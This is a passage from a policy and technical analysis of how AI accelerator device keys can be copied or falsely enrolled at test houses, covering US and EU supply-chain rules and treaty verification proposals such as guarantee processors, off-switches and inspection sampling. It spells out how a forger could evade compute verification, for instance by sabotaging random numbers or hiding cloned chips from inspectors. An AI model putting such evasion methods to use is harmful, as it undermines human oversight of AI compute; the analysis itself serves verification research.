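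An accredited supplier must keep control of the chips throughout its part of the process and protect them from tampering and reverse engineering. It also needs a security clearance, for which the government examines its staff and foreign owners. Foreign ownership doesn't automatically disqualify a company. GlobalFoundries has accredited plants in the United States although an Abu Dhabi state fund owns most of its shares, but it has had to accept security arrangements that limit the fund's influence. Similar arrangements would be useful to AMD in Penang.

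These controls, such as a guard on the signing room, cleared engineers and a record of who handled each chip, could make device keys harder to copy, provided that the plant treats the keys as part of what it must protect. However, the programme is mainly for custom military chips, and the Pentagon can buy ordinary commercial accelerators outside it.

The accreditation also protects only the American side. It gives the Pentagon good reason to believe that no foreign government has interfered with its chips. But a Chinese treaty inspector might trust an accredited plant less, because its staff have American security clearances and it works closely with the American military.

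### Europe's test of a supplier's home country

The European Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the EU Cybersecurity Act comes closest to covering what a government can make a company do. It would let the Commission designate countries that pose a cybersecurity concern. Suppliers based in or controlled from such a country could then face restrictions in critical parts of the European economy, and mobile network operators would have to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers within about three years. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it becomes law.

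The proposed criteria include whether a country makes companies report software and hardware flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether it lacks effective courts or independent oversight, and whether there is evidence of hostile cyber activity from the country. A test house in Suzhou would do badly on courts and oversight. The criteria are less suited to British or Australian orders, which a company can challenge but may have to keep secret.

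The proposal's home-country test applies to the supplier, whose home country may be a poor guide to who handles the keys. Tongfu would count as Chinese-controlled even for work done in Penang. An American designer that used a mainland Chinese test house would still be an American supplier, so a European data centre could buy its accelerators without the test covering the plant that handled their device keys.

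### What the attestations leave out

An approved test house could truthfully attest to the transistor count of 100,000 chips while one of its engineers copied the device keys from all of them, and nothing in the foundry rule would prompt anyone to look for the copies.

The paperwork could still help detect false enrolments. The foundry must report to BIS every quarter how many controlled AI chips it sold to authorised designers, which gives investigators a count that does not come from the test house. But the rule exempts foundries from reporting sales to approved designers, so there are no such reports for the companies that design most of the important American accelerators, including NVIDIA, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon.

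The November rule makes reliable counts more important because it requires a licence to supply a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H200 accelerators. An official counting those accelerators remotely would depend on their identities being genuine. BIS tells exporters to investigate customers and their owners, which may expose a front company but would not detect a chip with a cloned identity.

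The rules are still of some use in judging chip identities, because a company with a record of obeying export law and a valuable place on an approved list has something to lose from a forgery scandal. Like Tongfu in Penang, though, it would also have a reason to hide any forgery.

### Objections and the governments' answers

BIS estimated that the foundry rule would add 375 licence applications and 1,704 other submissions a year, which by its figures would take fewer than 600 hours of paperwork. This estimate excludes lost business. 이 reports concern that the November changes will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean test houses, because small designers without American approval were the main users of the closed routes. In the original rule, BIS argued that most orders could go ahead without a licence because designers in the favoured places provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue. That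 argument addresses the effect on foundries, but not the effect on small designers elsewhere, such as a start-up in Kuala Lumpur.

Country lists are also crude. A Malaysian designer with no Chinese investors now faces the same barrier as a Chinese front company in Malaysia, while KESM, a Malaysian test house, was on the approved list from the start and can still vouch for a Taiwanese customer's chips. BIS says that the five added countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and that designers can still apply for approval. Listing countries is a reasonable response to smuggling, since front companies are cheap to set up and hard to recognise. It is a much weaker guide to the risk of forged identities, because a high rate of smuggling is little evidence of whether a government would order a test house to copy keys.

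In Europe, Huawei objected that excluding suppliers by country of origin, without technical evidence, would be discriminatory. The Commission argues that some risks are not technical and that laboratory tests of equipment cannot find them. The Commission's argument is stronger for device keys, because examining a chip would not show whether a plant had kept a copy of its key. But the same reasoning would support Chinese restrictions on American chips, and European restrictions on them too if the criteria were applied evenly.

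China can also retaliate, and the threat has already affected American policy. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which put Nexperia at risk because of its owner, Wingtech. Washington suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce in which China eased its own controls on rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. A designer that relied on American ownership rules to screen its test houses would have seen those rules change twice in about six weeks without any change at the plants.

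## Proposals for verifying chips made in a distrusted country

Export regulators can refuse to accept a Chinese packager's assurances, but treaty inspectors have less choice. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would have to check chips that had passed through plants it distrusted. Several research groups have proposed ways to do this, but they write at length about altered chips and much less about unaltered chips whose device keys someone has copied.

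### Examining chips from an untrusted maker

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use separate devices that tap network traffic or measure power, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Only the first depends directly on the accelerators' own keys. Baker and colleagues think each method, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state that distrusted every device certificate would still have five methods left. The separate devices would probably have their own keys, though, which someone would have to install in another factory.

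Research on hardware security often assumes that the factory or test house may cheat but the designer is honest. Baker and colleagues also consider a dishonest designer, who could hide a backdoor in the design, sign malicious firmware or understate the chip's speed. They propose that the designer disclose the design of at least the security block. The verifier would then take a random sample of finished chips, strip them layer by layer, scan each one with an electron microscope as the layers are exposed, and check that the circuits match the design. The verifier would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses the security block, because a maker could include a perfect one as a decoy.

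A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, the verifier could take 100 identical chips, strip each to a different depth and scan the layers in parallel. This would destroy $3 million worth of chips at $30,000 each. The verifier could also scan only the security block.

Scanning has a good chance of exposing a sabotaged random number generator or a hidden port for reading keys. A foundry that changes a circuit normally changes it in every chip it prints from the same masks, so scanning a small sample is enough. But scanning cannot detect a clone, because copying a key does not change the chip it came from. Baker and colleagues ask for secure key generation and a way to revoke stolen keys, but a designer can revoke a key only after someone notices the theft.

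### Security processors from rival states

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a three-part report, suggests sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor". This processor monitors the data going in and out and signs statements about it, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key.

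The enclosure protects against an owner who attacks the device in a data centre, but not against a plant that copied the key before sealing the device. To address that risk, Petrie and colleagues rely on a general requirement that the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors satisfy all the parties.

In the second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding a guarantee processor to finished accelerators would be faster. A country that the verifier trusts could also make the part that holds the key, so the accelerator's own test house would have no important key to copy.

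The identity would then belong to the added part, which is easier to separate from the accelerator than a built-in part. A state that detached it could leave it answering challenges in the declared data centre and use the accelerator elsewhere. The inspector would then count an accelerator that was no longer there, even though no one had forged an identity.

Petrie and Aarne accept that states under inspection may help to design and make the devices and could plant flaws that are very hard to find. One of their answers is to put guarantee processors from several manufacturers in each device and compare what they do. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), applies this to two rival blocs. Each bloc makes a processor to the same specification, every device contains both, and the device locks if their outputs differ.

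The same design could be extended to chip identities. If each processor had its own device key and verifiers required both signatures, a clone would need a secret from each bloc, so a state could not produce one just by giving orders at home. It could still copy the keys made at home and steal the others, as Britain and the United States reportedly stole SIM keys from companies abroad. A third country would also have to trust the blocs not to forge identities together. Duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5 percent of the device's price to 10 percent.

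### An off-switch with no secret to copy

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that avoids device keys almost entirely. Thousands of small circuits are scattered across an accelerator, and each one stops some essential function unless it regularly receives a licence. To get a licence, the circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who signs it with a key kept off the chip. The circuit then checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. In the main design, the chip holds no secret that a test house could copy.

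However, an off-switch controls whether a chip may run and does not identify it. An inspector who wanted to count chips would still need device keys or some other identifier.

The foundry could also defeat the off-switch by sabotaging the random numbers. A million chips with 1,000 circuits each, receiving two licences per circuit per day, would use about 3.65 trillion licences in five years. A repeat is practically impossible with 128-bit random numbers, but if sabotage left only 40 unpredictable bits, there would be 1.1 trillion possible numbers, and the old licences would cover about 96 percent of them. A state that had collected those licences could keep running chips without permission.

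Petrie proposes scanning a sample of chips to find such changes, mixing several sources of randomness, and building some circuits to use a counter instead. Some of the backup designs again rely on secrets. One shares a 256-bit key with the authoriser, and another shares 10,000 secret bits. For the second, Petrie assumes that a trusted facility writes the bits into the chip, but a distrusted host state would prevent this.

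### Whether a forgery leaves evidence

Ansari rates how ready 20 mechanisms are. Physical inspections are possible now and chip registries could follow fairly soon, but guarantee processors and off-switches still need research. Ansari thinks editing thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor added at the design, packaging or foundry stage that spreads through a whole production run. The proposed standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections, is that tampering must leave evidence that someone can find later, but need not be impossible.

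That standard works when a state opens an enclosure or adds a circuit, but it is much harder to apply when a state copies keys. Evidence of copying would have to come from production records or the discovery of a duplicate identity, and stronger enclosures would not help with either.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that would work even if a hostile state had every device key. Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires far more access than a remote challenge, and covers only chips the inspectors have found. For new chips, the count would ideally begin at the fabrication plant.

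### Secrets added after delivery

If the owner adds a secret once the chip has left the factory, the plant's copy of the device key is no longer enough. Caliptra, the open-source security block, supports this. Besides the device secret set at the plant, it has fuses for "field entropy", which CHIPS Alliance says can be written in the production state. The chip combines the two secrets:

factory key = KDF(device secret)
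owner key = KDF(device secret, owner secret)

Here KDF is a function that turns secrets into keys and cannot be run backwards. The owner secret is 256 bits long, too long to guess. A plant that copied the device secret can compute the factory key but not the owner key.

This defence works only if verifiers learn the owner key from a reliable source. In Caliptra, the factory key normally signs the certificate for the owner key. A forger with a copy of the device secret could invent a different owner secret, derive a key from it and sign a certificate for that key with the copied factory key. A verifier who checked only the chain of signatures would accept that certificate. The owner therefore has to record the real owner key when the chip arrives, or sign it with its own certificate authority, and verifiers have to check against that record or signature.

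OpenTitan gives owners an authority of this kind. Its *Device Attestation* describes an identity certificate that the owner's authority signs. But a new signature does not help if the key it certifies comes only from factory secrets. *Identities and Root Keys* describes an intermediate key, linking maker and owner, that depends partly on a seed the maker installs during manufacture. A plant that had kept all the maker's secrets could probably compute that key too.

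CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification lists "malicious manufacturing" as a threat to both the device secret and field entropy. To counter it, Caliptra stores both in scrambled form, using a key that is built into the circuit design and shared by all chips of the same class. This would hinder a test house acting alone, but the foundry has the design and could in principle recover the key. The specification does not cover the test house's work or the security of manufacturing.

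Owner-added secrets suit a company that wants to protect its model weights from a fake accelerator, but they suit a treaty less well because the owner may be the state under inspection. If China had copies of the device secrets and also chose the owner secrets for its own data centre, it could clone the chips there as easily as if no owner secrets had been added. To prevent this, the inspector would have to supply at least part of each owner secret and enter it without the owner seeing it. If the inspector supplied all of it, the owner might fear that the inspector's government would clone the chips, so each side should probably contribute a part.

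CHIPS Alliance presents renewable identities as a benefit because a chip's new owner does not inherit the previous owner's identity. But an inspector who followed chips by their owner keys would lose track of a chip each time it was sold, unless someone recorded the change.

### A signature from a second country

Moving the signing machine out of the host state makes false enrolment harder. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, lists three arrangements. The buyer may run the provisioning itself. The chip's maker may set the device secret and securely send the certificate request to the buyer, who signs it when the chip arrives. A maker that sells on the open market may instead sign the certificate before shipping.

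The second arrangement helps prevent false enrolment. Suppose a cloud company in Ireland orders 10,000 accelerators that are tested at a plant in Suzhou, and the plant sends 10,500 certificate requests. The company signs only the requests that match chips it has unpacked and challenged, so the extra 500 requests never produce valid certificates. The plant can still clone any chip whose secret it knows, because the company would have signed the real chip's request.

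If a treaty moves the signing of chip certificates to another country, the government there can forge identities instead. With the signing machine on its territory, it can certify keys that exist only in software, without needing a test plant. Verifiers could instead require two signatures, one from each rival country, so that neither government could issue a certificate alone. Petrie proposes a similar arrangement for licences, in which several independent parties jointly control the keys.

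But both signing offices would depend on what the plant told them. If the plant sent a well-formed request for a chip that did not exist, both might sign it in good faith. Each government could also stop shipments by refusing to sign. That could give it serious leverage in a dispute like the one over Nexperia, and a designer might well accept a higher risk of forgery to avoid giving governments that power.

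### Matching dies to certificates

Signing offices need an independent count of chips. Take the earlier test house that receives 100,000 chips, of which 97,000 pass and 3,000 fail. Suppose they came from 2,000 wafers with 60 dies each, or 120,000 dies, and wafer sort rejected 20,000. When the batch is finished, these numbers should satisfy

dies made = chips shipped + dies rejected + chips scrapped

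and the number of valid certificates should equal the number of chips shipped. Enrolling 500 keys that exist only in software would leave a surplus of 500 certificates.

To hide the surplus, the test house could report that it shipped 500 more chips. Shipped chips and rejects would then add up to more than the number of dies made, unless someone also lowered the reported number of rejects. If one company did both the wafer sort and the final test, it could report 19,500 rejects instead of 20,000. That would raise the reported yield from 83.3 to 83.8 percent, which looks like ordinary variation between batches. The count therefore needs an independent record of wafer sort, or inspectors who count the scrap. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would also stop the plant from keeping rejects with working keys.

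Counting should be a feasible way to detect false enrolments, but even a perfect count cannot reveal clones. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so inspectors would not have to start in many places.

Publishing every certificate in a log, as certificate authorities now do for websites, would let a rival state compare the total with its own count. If verifiers rejected any certificate missing from the log, the designer could not issue certificates secretly. OpenTitan describes a similar scheme, in which a chip signs its own certificate and verifiers look it up in a device registry. Whoever runs the registry can add false entries, so it needs outside witnesses too. A log would also show how many accelerators a company makes, and a state buying them for its armed forces might object to that.

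### Rival inspectors in the same plant

Aarne and Petrie would place representatives of each major bloc in every facility that makes guarantee processors. The facilities would also have security cameras, strict access controls and background checks on staff. Manufacturing machines could be locked so that switching to a different chip design would require approval from an international body. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips.

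Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so two blocs with one post each would need about ten people per plant. This would cost little compared with the value of the chips.

The foreign inspectors would be most useful against acts that someone has to perform on the factory floor. If security officers brought 500 public keys to the signing machine, an inspector who did not answer to their government would be watching. The inspectors could also check which test program was running and follow rejected chips to the crusher. The host state could still give engineers secret orders, but the engineers would have to carry them out while inspectors were present.

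Copying a key file is much harder to see, especially if someone does it remotely. If keys are injected, inspectors would have to guard every server and backup that held the file, whereas with sealed keys they would mainly have to confirm that the ports closed before the chip generated its key. An inspector could also steal keys for another government. The host state would have to exempt inspectors from laws that restrict audits, such as China's Counterespionage Law.

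Random routing would limit what a single compromised plant could achieve. Aarne and Petrie suggest assigning chips from each production line to test sites at random, and giving each customer as random a mix as possible. If a designer used four test houses in four countries, a state that wanted to clone all 2,000 accelerators in a particular data centre could expect its test house to have tested only about 500 of them, though it could still clone those. The state would also have trouble targeting a particular customer, because the plant would not know where a chip was going.

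### How large a sample would catch a clone?

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000. If a batch contains 1,000 altered devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. This assumes that the examiners can recognise an altered device when they examine one.

A clone gives them nothing to recognise unless they find both the original and the copy. Suppose that inspectors visit devices in data centres and record the identity and exact location of each. If they check each device independently with probability *p*, they see both members of a cloned pair with probability *p*². With 1,000 pairs, the chance of catching none is

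(1 − p²)^1000

The forger's probability of escaping detection is about 0.90 at *p* = 1 percent and about 0.00004 at *p* = 10 percent. The table compares clones with chips that an inspector can see are altered or missing.

| Share of devices checked | Chance of catching at least one of 1,000 cloned pairs | Chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered or missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
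| 1% | 9.5% | 99.996% |
| 5% | 92% | Almost certain |
| 10% | 99.996% | Almost certain |

Inspectors can improve their chances by keeping old records. If they check a new random 1 percent of devices every week, after five weeks they will have seen about 4.9 percent at least once, and the chance of catching a pair with the same identity rises from 9.5 percent to about 91 percent. This works only if chips stay where they are or owners report every move. Otherwise an owner can explain a duplicate by saying the chip moved to another data centre between the two visits.

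Large samples are much less useful against a forger who needs only a few clones. With ten pairs and a 10 percent sample, the chance of catching none is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. This method is unlikely to catch a spy who wants to impersonate one accelerator and receive a company's model weights.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose there are ten equal data centres and the inspectors check every device in one of them, chosen at random. Each device still has a 10 percent chance of being checked. But if the forger always puts the original and its copy in different data centres, the inspectors have no chance of finding both in a single visit.

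A careful forger would keep the copies away from inspectors. If inspectors check originals with probability *p* and copies with probability *q*, the chance of catching none of 1,000 pairs becomes (1 − pq)^1000. At *p* = 10 percent and *q* = 0.1 percent, it is back to about 0.90. If the copies are at a secret site, *q* is zero and this check can't catch the forger, however many originals the inspectors see. Copying the keys of rejected chips has much the same effect.

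A search for duplicates would also miss the treaty fraud described earlier, in which a program answers for accelerators that have moved to a secret site. An inspector could detect this fraud by asking to see the accelerator behind each answer and finding an ordinary server in just one case. If 1,000 accelerators have moved, checking 1 percent of the declared devices this way leaves a 0.99^1000 chance, or about 0.00004, of missing all the substitutions. That is as reliable as a 10 percent search for duplicates and takes a tenth of the visits.

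Each false enrolment has its own key and certificate, so a search for duplicates would miss it even if inspectors checked every device. Inspectors would instead have to pick certificates from the designer's list and ask to see the matching chips. If 500 of 100,500 certificates are false, a random sample of 600 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false certificate.

The owner would then have to produce a chip that does not exist, but might say that it was broken, sold or in transit. If owners were unable to produce 2 percent of genuine chips, all for innocent reasons, the 600 requests would turn up about 12 innocent failures and 3 false certificates. The inspectors would have to investigate all 15 to tell them apart, which would be far easier if every broken chip had gone to a facility that both sides trusted.
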